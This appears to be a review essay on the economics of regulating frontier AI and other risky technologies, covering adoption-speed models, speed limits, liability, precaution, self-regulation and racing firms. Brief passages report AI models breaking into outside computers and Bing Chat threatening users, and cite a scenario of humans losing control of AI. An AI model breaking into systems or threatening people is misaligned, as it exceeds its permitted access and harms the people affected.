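*N* − *O* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (lifetime cost of being stuck).

*N* and *O* are the industry's yearly output with the new and old technologies. *μ* is the current chance that the new technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate of disaster if it is, and *η* is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. Adoption should start with the least dangerous uses and speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

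Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should usually spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman's example discounts the future at 4% a year. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, the damage in an industry that cannot stop using it grows at the same rate, and each dollar of yearly damage has a lifetime cost of about $71. If it improves by 3.8% a year, the lifetime cost is $500. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. Full adoption takes about 40 years at 2.6% growth and almost 60 at 3.8%.

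The direction of the result is more useful than these figures, which are not forecasts. The 60-year result comes from a growth rate just below the discount rate, where small changes have large effects. The example also starts with the new technology no more productive than the old one, so there is little reason to adopt it early even if it is safe.

Firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this, but the government would need to know how much harm each industry might do. A simpler policy bans the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date and allows it in the others. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this policy is better than no regulation. It also requires less of a regulator who cannot see inside firms, since it is usually easier to tell whether an industry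 uses a technology than how carefully it does so.

### When only use brings the evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that society learns at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had also assumed, in their earlier case for delay, that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land.

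Joshua Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so no harm can be discovered in that period if nobody uses it.

An invented example with Gans's set-up shows the effect. AI yields $1 billion of benefits in each period. There is a 35% chance that it also does $3 billion of harm in each period. Using it everywhere for one period would lose $50 million on average, so a government that could learn nothing would not allow it.

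But full use reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, the government withdraws it, and if it isn't, the economy gains another $1 billion. Ignoring discounting, the second period is worth $650 million on average, which easily covers the first-period loss. The government therefore adopts AI fully, though it would have rejected it without the prospect of learning.

If adoption is irreversible, using AI throughout the economy from the start loses $100 million on average over the two periods, because use must continue even if it proves harmful. Adopting AI in half the economy first, then expanding if no harm appears, gains $100 million. A limited trial can therefore serve both caution and experiment.

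Gans compares what a government should do in the first period with what it would do if it could learn nothing. A government is optimistic if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm on average.

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

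Laboratory tests work best where the laboratory resembles real-world conditions, as it often does for drugs and building materials. Gans expects laboratory tests to miss harms that depend on how people respond. For instance, a test of a social media algorithm may find nothing wrong, although the algorithm changes people's behaviour once millions use it.

The argument for learning by use is strong for harms that are visible, gradual and reversible. Gans has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, because the danger may be discovered only when the catastrophe happens. It also assumes that the government finds out when harm occurs. A developer that uses a model internally may learn a great deal from failures that the regulator never hears about. Requiring developers to report incidents would bring the regulator closer to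 the position it has in Gans's model, and so would strengthen the case for letting firms proceed.

Gans also asks whether governments should invest in ways to limit the damage, such as better cybersecurity. Where society learns about AI by using it and can reverse course, such investment reduces the need for rapid adoption, because an undetected harm would be less severe. Gans favours funding alternative AI designs too, because a regulator needs something safer for firms to switch to if the dominant design turns out to be harmful.

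### Limiting the speed of a technology

People learn about real technologies both by scaling them up and as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns in both ways about a technology that nobody can scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, either because others would suffer much of the harm or because it would collect an outsized share of the gains.

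They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale up each period. As an invented example, a government could let a developer quadruple the computing power behind its largest model each year, raise the cap after a year of reassuring tests, and freeze it after a serious incident.

The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now. The firm can always go slower. If a firm this willing to take risks slows down anyway, it has probably learned something bad, and society benefits from its caution. If the firm goes as fast as the cap allows, the expected outcome for society is as good as it would have been with the regulator in control.

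Within their model, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. They also show that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never later want to replace. This matters because a firm that expects a rule to change may alter its behaviour to influence the new one.

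The guarantee depends on the quality of the regulator's own information. If the regulator wrongly believes a technology is probably safe, it will set a generous cap. The model also makes the penalty for breaking the cap infinite, so no firm ever breaks it. Real regulators have much weaker penalties and would need to measure how far a technology has advanced. For AI, the usual measure is computing power, which is easier to monitor than most of what happens inside a developer but is a poor indicator of how dangerous a system is.

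Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from scaling them up. They wrote this in June 2026, shortly before several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside computers.

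### Promising both safety and speed

A regulator may also want to promise that caution will not last too long, for example because a rival country might catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) asks whether a government can guarantee both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline for AI development. The answer depends on how much protection each month of safety research produces, which nobody has measured.

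Gan takes the numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to slow AI development. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. The deadline allows another 12 months, for a total of 30.

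Without any safety research, the danger from operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. If a developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the work would take 17.2 months in total, which fits within 30 months. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan's central estimate, no policy would allow both promises to be kept.

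This minimum is generous because it leaves no computing power for building the model, so Gan tests a more practical schedule. The developer spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its models at the original pace and uses its spare computing power for more safety research. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the developer can then maintain the original pace with one-eighth of its computing power instead of one-half.

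The schedule meets both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the central estimate. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years and receive nothing for the first 30 months.

In this model, slowing down helps only if researchers use the extra time to make the systems safer. Each advance in capability adds danger, however long the advance takes, and so does each month that a dangerous system is in operation. A slower pace leaves the first source of danger unchanged and increases the second.

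The 75% figure is a judgement, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10% for comparable outcomes. Gan's limits on productivity stay the same at lower probabilities only because the ceiling falls with them. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the ceiling did not change, the final model would need just over two halvings, or about six months of research at the same productivity.

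Gan also assumes that the developer follows the rule and that outside assessors can measure the monthly risk, which no one can yet do reliably for a frontier model. A government should probably find out how productive safety research is before promising both a ceiling and a deadline.

### Checking before or after launch

A government can also divide its checks between the periods before and after a product's launch. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares three tools: requiring approval before launch, ordering a withdrawal afterwards, and relying on liability.

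In their model, a firm tests a product before launch, and everyone keeps learning about it afterwards. Under the ideal policy, the firm abandons a project when confidence in it falls too low, launches when confidence rises high enough, and withdraws the product if enough bad news accumulates. Without regulation, the firm launches immediately and never withdraws.

Full liability produces the ideal result if the firm also receives all the benefits of a good product. But a vaccine, for example, also protects people who never buy it. Its maker would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit, so it would test too few promising vaccines and withdraw them too readily.

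Henry and colleagues conclude that the best combination depends on these wider benefits:

- **Small benefits to others.** The agency should set ideal standards for approval and withdrawal, and use liability to discourage firms from testing too many doubtful products.
- **Large benefits to others.** The agency should drop liability and apply lenient standards, so that firms have enough reason to develop the product.

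They see this pattern in practice. Ordinary consumer products need little approval but face a lot of liability, while drugs go through long trials and, in their account, face little liability. Drugs take an average of 12 years to get from early testing to US approval. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some governments protected vaccine makers from lawsuits, which fits their account of drugs.

The model relies on withdrawal to limit the damage if a launch goes wrong. A company can stop selling an AI system, but nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded or stolen. A system used only inside the company has no launch at which an agency could step in, unless the law creates one. The large benefits of AI therefore don't justify giving its developers lenient approval and no liability.

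The choice of tools also affects who investigates harms. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) study a firm that must divert resources from its product to investigate the product's harms, and a regulator that can investigate only after launch. They conclude that whoever can investigate more cheaply should do most of it, which would be regulators in aerospace, where methods for evaluating harm are well established, and firms on digital platforms, where regulators find harm costly to assess.

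In their model, the rules that produce the best regulatory decisions after launch give the firm no reason to investigate beforehand. If the regulator allows products whose harms are unknown, a firm that discovers a harm only exposes itself to fines. If the regulator bans such products but imposes the maximum fine for any harm that comes to light, the firm earns nothing by disclosing it. To make the firm investigate, the government has to accept some worse decisions later, such as occasional bans on products worth allowing.

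When firms race for a market, each investigates less because it fears falling behind. Total investigation can still rise because more firms are investigating.

### Delay that produces no evidence

Regulators may also wait because they fear blame. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose critics will eventually learn whether a product was good and compare the regulator's decision with the best one it could have made. The regulator cannot assign probabilities, so it tries to minimize its worst possible mistake.

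Suppose a new drug could be up to 60 points better than the existing treatment or up to 40 points worse. Approving it for everyone risks a loss of 40 points per patient, and rejecting it risks a loss of 60. Approving it for 60% of patients limits the average loss to 24 points either way, because 60% of 40 and 40% of 60 are both 24. Delay has a similar effect, since it keeps the drug from some of the patients who would have used it.

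So the regulator delays or restricts the product even though it expects to learn nothing in the meantime. Malladi quotes Henry Miller, a former scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose team was ready to recommend a new type of insulin after four months. Miller's supervisor refused to approve it so quickly, warning that if anything went wrong, people would say the FDA had rushed it, "and we'll be toast".

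Malladi adds that after companies have submitted all their evidence, FDA reviews have taken from a week to 82 months, although the agency approves nearly every drug that reaches this stage. Some of that variation surely comes from the difficulty of the files, but a regulator who waits may not be gathering evidence. A government that delays an AI rule should be able to say what it expects to learn and who will find it out, because otherwise the delay has no option value.

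### The precautionary principle and its critics

The models start from the probability of danger or replace it with the worst case. In political debates, people disagree about whether a risk is real enough to count at all. Under the precautionary principle, a government may act against a serious danger before science has confirmed it. The best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. Under that version, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

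Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the principle is part of general international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about how large the risk is and that lawyers still debate what the principle requires. Even if they are right about the duty to act, a government would still have to decide which rule to write.

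The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a well-known objection to stronger versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation creates risks too, so a principle that forbids every step that might cause serious harm also forbids regulating. Restricting nuclear power, for example, may lead a country to burn more coal. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to provide clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

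This objection is weaker against the Rio version, which only requires that governments not use uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Sunstein also accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as governments consider the costs and new dangers of those precautions.

Defenders of "permissionless innovation", such as the policy analyst Adam Thierer, go further. They think people should be free to try new technologies by default, and governments should deal with problems as they appear. Many predicted harms never occur, people adapt to some that do, and existing laws against fraud or negligence cover some of the rest. Early restrictions also prevent society from learning by trial and error.

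Some economic research supports this view. Gans's model favours rapid adoption when people learn by use and can reverse their choices. Gans also cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible, which suggests that the prospect of stricter law can be enough to discourage inventors. Figueroa and colleagues mention the US ban on cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, as a precaution that other countries' experience did little to justify. But they also give examples of precaution that prevented severe harm, including the elimination of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

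The case for permissionless innovation is weakest where harm cannot be reliably corrected afterwards. The public cannot react to practices it cannot see, and courts cannot undo a catastrophe. Thierer and others allow exceptions for serious and irreversible harm, so the dispute over frontier AI is largely about whether it qualifies for one.

### How much proof a rule needs

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from critics of AI regulation who say that the evidence is missing. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Martin Casado, a technology investor, argued that governments should first establish what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that there are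 no past data to check estimates of the danger from artificial general intelligence against.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a serious problem for any calculation like the one above, because the result depends on *q* and nobody can measure *q*. A partial answer is to work out how high *q* must be for acting early to be better than waiting. With the other numbers unchanged and no value placed on evidence, the threshold is 12.5%. People who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is well above or well below that. If they can't, the calculation will not settle whether to act early.

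Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily test whether a model will insult a group of people, for example, but subtler biases are harder to find.

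A good safety record can also be misleading when the feared event is rare. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues think those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries demanded more proof to delay regulation. That history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks is stalling.

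Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a use, while process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them assess risks and keep records. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it does not justify postponing process rules, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

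Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules governing AI developers. A government could make developers register their most advanced models, including those they never release, and report serious incidents. It could require risk assessments by the company and by outsiders, and protect staff who report violations. Courts could compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. Casper and colleagues found that in February 2025 the United States had fully met only one goal, by setting up a government AI institute.

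Requiring records matters because firms have a reason not to write things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help someone suing them. If the law requires risk assessments, a firm can no longer protect itself by having no documents.

The economics supports the distinction, although "process" is a broad label. Suppose a light rule requires only registration and incident reports. It removes 5% of the risk during the wait, compared with 50% for the demanding standard in the earlier calculation. It costs 0.3 instead of 4, and a further 1 instead of 20 if it survives needlessly, though half of such rules survive. Its benefit is 0.6 plus the value of its evidence, and its expected cost is 0.75. The light rule is therefore worth adopting if its evidence is worth more than 0.15, while the threshold for the demanding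 standard is 1.6.

The case for the light rule also depends less on the disputed probability. If each rule produced evidence worth 0.5, the light one would be worth adopting once *q* exceeded about 5%, and the demanding one only above about 12%. But the light rule leaves 95% of the danger in place during the wait, so anyone who thinks a disaster is likely soon will find it inadequate, however much evidence it produces.

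Some of the 15 goals would burden developers much more than registration would. A thorough outside assessment requires skilled people and access to secrets, and it may delay a launch. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. That is a fair reply for those companies, but it is less convincing for a smaller competitor that the same law might cover.

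Critics also worry that process rules are a first step towards stricter ones. Casper and colleagues respond that legislators would adopt stricter rules only if the evidence persuaded them. This may be too optimistic, since an agency can also expand a rule out of habit or fear of blame, as Malladi's regulator might. A sunset clause would address the worry more directly.

Many supporters of evidence-based policy want similar measures. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that policy should rest on scientific evidence and help to generate it. Where experts disagree about a risk, the article recommends that policymakers look for ways to produce evidence faster. Stanford HAI's summary of the article, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, adds that governments should help scientists reach consensus, including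 on what they do not know. It suggests building on an international AI safety report by almost 100 experts.

Casper and colleagues had criticised a 2024 article that made an earlier version of this proposal. The article called for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies and set four goals, including a list of possible risks and a plan matching policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues found these goals too vague for anyone to tell when governments had met them. They also objected that the article did not disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to companies that regulation might affect. A general note that some authors had other affiliations was later added to the article.

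The two groups agree on more than these criticisms suggest. Both want governments to collect evidence now and to require stronger proof before imposing rules that are costly or hard to reverse. They disagree mainly about which rules are light enough to adopt immediately and whether those rules should be compulsory. When practices are hidden, Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument for compulsory rules, because a firm with something to hide is the least likely to disclose it voluntarily. California's 2025 law already requires some disclosure.

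A government that acts early can also plan to revise its rules. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends this as the default for new technologies, with regular reviews as information arrives. It treats extreme risks separately and advises governments to work through possible disasters before any sign of them appears. It also warns that firms may evade a rule or provoke a backlash against it, so governments should prepare to cope with harm as well as to prevent it.

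## Models of public pressure and voluntary action by firms

A government has less need for a minimal standard if firms would take the same precautions without one. Self-regulation is costly restraint that a firm or industry adopts without a legal requirement. A profit-seeking firm might choose it to end a boycott, head off a law, or prevent a disaster that could destroy its business.

The economist David Baron coined the term private politics for attempts to change a firm's conduct through campaigns, boycotts and publicity instead of law. In 1995, for example, Greenpeace activists occupied Brent Spar, an old offshore oil storage facility that Shell planned to sink, and organised a boycott. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40%, and the company dropped the plan after two months.

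Activists boycotted Nestlé for years over its marketing of infant formula, but won only minor concessions that the company later went back on. In 2003 India's government effectively banned the promotion of formula. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how such contests unfold between an activist group, a firm and a regulator, each of which can act at any moment.

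### A boycott as a contest of endurance

Suppose first that there is no regulator. Self-regulation would cost the firm *c* a year and be worth *b* a year to the activists. A boycott costs the firm *h* a year and the activists *e* a year. The firm would rather self-regulate than face a permanent boycott, so *h* is larger than *c*.

Either side can end the boycott, the firm by changing its conduct and the activists by giving up. Each would prefer the other to quit first, which makes the boycott a war of attrition. In the equilibrium that Egorov and Harstad concentrate on, neither side knows when the other will quit, and each is just willing to continue. If *r* is the yearly discount rate and the firm's reputation doesn't recover after the boycott, the yearly rates of quitting are

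firm: *r* × *e* / *b*

activists: *r* × (*h* − *c*) / *c*.

In an invented example with a 5% discount rate, a boycott costs the activists $40 million a year, and success would be worth $20 million a year to them. The boycott costs the firm $30 million a year, and giving in would cost it $10 million a year. Each side then quits at a rate of 10% a year, so the boycott lasts five years on average and succeeds half the time.

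Now suppose the activists care twice as much, so that success is worth $40 million a year. The firm's rate of giving in falls to 5%, and the boycott succeeds only one time in three. Activists who care more will continue with a smaller chance of winning, and in equilibrium their chance is smaller. This result depends on the activists being unable to commit to a long boycott in advance. The model also has equilibria in which one side gives up immediately, so the example is better read as a warning that strong feelings don't guarantee success than as a forecast.

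A firm may also change its practices before any boycott starts. In the model, companies with famous brands are more likely to do so because they have more to lose from the initial bad publicity. But the threat of a boycott has to be believable, and in this equilibrium the boycott itself is worth nothing on average to the activists, so they start one only if the launch brings them something else, such as publicity or new members.

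### Acting before the regulator does

The next case replaces the activists with a regulator who can impose the same change by law. A legal requirement would cost the regulator an extra *q* a year for monitoring and the firm an extra *k* a year for paperwork, so both would prefer the firm to make the change voluntarily.

The difficulty is that a regulator who expected the firm to act soon would wait, and a firm that expected the regulator to wait would do nothing. Each must keep the other uncertain. If the change is worth *s* a year to the regulator, the equilibrium rates are

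firm acts: *r* × (*s* − *q*) / *q*

regulator acts: *r* × *c* / *k*.

Suppose *s* is 100, *q* is 20, *c* is 10 and *k* is 5, again with a 5% discount rate. The firm acts at a rate of 20% a year and the regulator at 10%. The average wait is 3.3 years, and the change comes by law one time in three.

If the regulator's extra cost doubles to 40, the firm's rate falls to 7.5% because the firm can exploit the regulator's reluctance. The average wait grows to 5.7 years. Although regulation is now more expensive for the regulator, the probability that the change comes by law rises to 57%.

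Self-regulation saves administrative costs in this model, but the delay cancels the saving. If the firm could not self-regulate, the regulator would act on the first day and gain 80 a year. When the firm can self-regulate, the regulator sometimes gains 100 a year, but only after a wait, and on average it does no better than if it had acted on the first day. The firm is better off because its expected burden falls from 15 a year to the equivalent of 10. The activists are worse off because they get about 86% of what an immediate law would have given them.

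In Egorov and Harstad's model, the option to self-regulate helps activists and hurts the firm when there is no regulator, but helps the firm and hurts activists when there is one. They think their predictions fit the fact that the United States has more activism and self-regulation, while Europe relies more on public regulation.

When the model includes activists, a firm and a regulator, a boycott brings a law sooner. Activists will take on the burden of a boycott only if it speeds up either self-regulation or a law. The firm's rate of self-regulation is fixed at the level that keeps the regulator willing to wait, so the rate at which the regulator acts has to rise, even though the regulator in the model doesn't care about boycotts. This result is less secure than the one about delay, because Egorov and Harstad also find an equilibrium in which the regulator does nothing during the boycott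 and the firm acts faster.

### Offering enough to prevent a campaign

Voluntary restraint can also stop a campaign for a law from starting. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, compare consumers entering politics to a competitor entering a market. In their theory, firms deter consumers from entering politics by treating them better, whereas an established company usually deters a competitor by making entry less profitable.

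Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to consumers, but organising to get it would cost them $30 million. Campaigning would give them a net gain of $70 million. If firms voluntarily provide $75 million of the benefit, the law would add only $25 million, which is less than the cost of organising. So consumers do not campaign, and they are $5 million better off than if they had.

The public does much worse if organising is expensive. If a campaign would cost $90 million to organise, firms can prevent it by offering slightly more than $10 million. Organising is probably more expensive when practices are hidden, because people have to discover a practice before they can organise against it.

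Maxwell and colleagues also found that a growing threat of regulation led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. They measured the threat by increases in the membership of conservation groups. Membership may grow for reasons that also affect pollution, so the evidence is only suggestive. It also concerns emissions that outsiders can measure.

The people who demand laws do seem to respond to voluntary programmes. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, describes experiments in which relatively modest environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

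### When campaigners cannot see the conduct

These results assume that outsiders know whether the firm has changed. In a 2013 version of their paper, Egorov and Harstad note that a firm would never self-regulate if third parties could not verify it, or if the firm could not commit to continuing once the threat had passed. A boycott would then be pointless if there were no regulator, and any regulator would impose the rule immediately because it would have no reason to wait.

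That is a strong argument against delaying a rule in the hope of voluntary action that nobody can check. It gives less support to the claim that the rule will work, because the model's regulator can always enforce the change by paying *q*, while a real regulator may also be unable to see the practice.

A firm can also announce a change and not make it, an option the model leaves out. If a published promise to run safety tests stops a campaign, a developer will run the tests only if it expects to lose more from exposure than it saves by skipping them, the same comparison a firm makes when it faces fines.

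Campaigners can reward only what they see, so public pressure may lead firms to make statements instead of taking more care. A firm's promise could even leave the public less safe than no promise, if it persuades officials to delay a law. In the experiments on environmental programmes, modest commitments were enough to reduce demand for regulation, and firms can make larger commitments if they don't intend to keep them.

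Pressure can still work on practices that the public can observe, such as publishing a safety framework or letting in an outside assessor. Campaigners who can't judge the quality of a developer's tests may therefore do better to demand that it give access to assessors who can.

### News coverage as a substitute for inspection

Journalists sometimes uncover hidden practices. After the *Guardian* reported that Apple's contractors were listening to private recordings made by its voice assistant, Siri, the company apologised and began asking users to opt in. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such coverage could make AI developers behave safely without government enforcement.

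In this model, developers sell either safe or unsafe products. Users can adopt every product, reject every product, or follow a news source. A careful source charges its readers and usually identifies a developer's conduct correctly, while a careless source is free and no more accurate than a coin toss. Over time, developers and users copy whichever strategies are successful.

The payoffs imply a simple condition. Making safe products is more profitable than making unsafe ones only if

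*m* × (2*a* − 1) × *B* > *C*,

where *m* is the share of users who follow the careful source, *a* is that source's accuracy, *B* is what a developer earns from each adoption, and *C* is the extra cost of safety for each potential customer. Readers of the careful source adopt a safe product with probability *a* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *a*. The other users treat both products alike, so they give developers no reason to be safe.

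The table shows the most that a developer would spend on safety, as a percentage of its earnings from an adoption.

| Accuracy of the careful source | All users follow it | Half of users follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 40% |
| 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Users must also find the careful source worth paying for. In one of the paper's settings, the source is right 90% of the time and costs 0.05, a safe product is worth 0.4 to a user, and an unsafe one does 0.8 of harm. Following the source is then the best choice only when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Users do better to reject every product below that range and to trust every product above it.

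When most products are safe, users therefore tend to stop paying for careful reporting. Unsafe developers then take advantage of them, and the reporting becomes valuable again. In simulations, this cycle continued indefinitely when 50% of developers were safe at the start, but when only 45% were, the market collapsed until no developer was safe and no user adopted anything. In a setting where safety was cheaper, 38.6% of more than a million starting points led to collapse. In another version of the model, small populations whose members occasionally tried a random strategy could escape a collapse.

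Accurate reporting is the hardest condition to meet for practices inside a company. Reporters can test a released chatbot themselves, but they mostly depend on leaks to learn about internal practices. If that lowers their accuracy to 60%, coverage can support only cheap precautions, even when every user reads it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also consider only harm to users, not to bystanders.

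### Why rivals might slow down to avoid a disaster

If an accident would end a firm's business, the firm has a reason to prevent it even if no inspector, court or customer ever learns how careful it was. But moving faster than rivals may be profitable, and a firm that slows down alone may lose its market to one of them.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to advance their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold marks how advanced the technology can be without risk, given the current state of safety research and public institutions. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm's technology advances at full speed. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

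A firm is racing if it goes at full speed and pacing if it keeps level with the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that profits grow 5% a year if both firms pace and 10% if both race. If only one races, its profits grow 25% a year and the other's shrink 10%. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same however far the leader is past the threshold. What the firms do then depends on the yearly rate of disaster:

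- **Below 5%**, they race. Racing together adds 5 percentage points of growth, which is worth more to them than avoiding the risk.
- **Between 5% and 20%**, they may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other. Both would be better off pacing, but a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 20 points of growth.
- **Above 20%**, pacing is still an equilibrium, but constant racing isn't. A leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

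When the rate of disaster is in the upper ranges, self-interest alone can lead both firms to pace themselves, which is encouraging. In the lowest range they race, and the risk can still be alarming. With these numbers, two well-informed firms would race at a 4% yearly rate of disaster, which adds up to about one chance in three over ten years, because, as with liability, they count only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms bore some of society's losses.

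In the pacing equilibrium, two tied firms pause if they are slightly past the threshold and race if they are far past it. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing technology stays risky until safety catches up. The firms also give up growth while they wait.

Suppose the yearly rate of disaster is 10% and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Pacing from the threshold is then worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit, and racing is worth 6.7 times. If safety needs one year to catch up, pausing and then pacing is worth 8.7 times current profit, so the firms pause. If it needs six years, pausing is worth only 5.3 times, partly because there is a 45% chance that the disaster happens during the wait. The firms therefore keep racing, and the danger continues for as long as they do. They switch from pausing to racing when the wait exceeds about 3.2 years.

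Firms' self-interest is therefore least reliable when the technology is furthest ahead of safety, so a government that relies on it has a reason to act while the gap is small. Faster safety research also helps, because it shortens the time firms must wait for safety to catch up and widens the range of risks at which they are willing to pace their development.

When one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up. The leader may stop to let it catch up, because both firms can pace once they are level. The leader won't stop if safety is too far behind, and it may race a little further before stopping.

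### Hidden progress and the temptation to cheat

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms cannot see each other's work. Fudenberg and Koh analyse a version in which a rival's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a fixed lag. Each firm paces until it discovers that its rival has not, and then races. A firm that cheats can build a lead during the lag and keep it after the rival responds.

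Using the same invented growth rates and 15% discount rate, their formulas give the following limits:

| Yearly rate of disaster past the threshold | Longest wait for which tied firms will pause | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | They never pause | Pacing never survives |
| 6% | 11 months | 8 months |
| 8% | 2.3 years | 2 years |
| 10% | 3.2 years | 3.3 years |

At a 6% rate, keeping progress secret for a year would be enough to destroy an arrangement that both firms prefer. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside a company, and give the nonprofit METR as an example. An evaluator who reported internal progress would shorten the period of secrecy and make cheating less attractive.

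In the middle range of risk, a disclosure rule that lets each firm see the other's progress might be enough to slow both down, without a government order to do so. The firms could still end up racing if each expected the other to race.

The model is less reassuring about internal use. In the version with a lag, both profits and danger begin when a firm deploys its technology, so technology used only by staff poses no risk. The firms also agree on how dangerous the technology is. If one firm believed the rate of disaster was 4% and the other believed it was 10%, the optimistic firm would have no reason to pace, and the worried one could not sustain the arrangement alone. Such disagreements would presumably be more likely with more developers.

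### How one firm's accident harms its industry

A catastrophe can worry a whole industry even if it doesn't put every firm out of business. Barnett and King describe a "commons problem" in which one firm's error harms the others, so all of them share the risk. The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, an article on King's research, discusses the 1984 poison gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Chemical companies faced financial losses and tighter regulation after each successive accident, whoever was at fault, and the share prices of companies with related operations fell within days.

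When people can't see how careful each company is, they treat an accident at one as evidence about all of them. If they could see, they would learn little about the rest from an accident at a careless company. Suppose the public thinks an industry is equally likely to be careful, with a 1% yearly chance of an accident at each firm, or careless, with a 10% chance. After an accident at one firm, the public should raise its estimate of the chance that the whole industry is careless from 50% to 91%.

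A shared reputation gives firms a reason to care about each other's safety, but it weakens the reward for their own, because a firm suffers for its neighbours' mistakes even if it is careful and bears only part of the damage if it is careless. Suppose an accident at any one of five firms would cost each of them $10 billion. A $200 million precaution that cut one firm's chance of an accident by 1 percentage point would save that firm $100 million on average and the five together $500 million. The firm wouldn't pay for it alone, although the industry as a whole would gain.

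Firms in an industry share a reputation, and they could protect it by setting joint standards and checking each other, as American nuclear operators do through their own industry body. Rivals' engineers may also recognise poor practice that a government inspector would miss. But the firms could protect their reputation by merely appearing careful. Barnett and King note that studies of several important self-regulatory institutions found benefits for the firms but no evidence that the institutions limited harmful practices.

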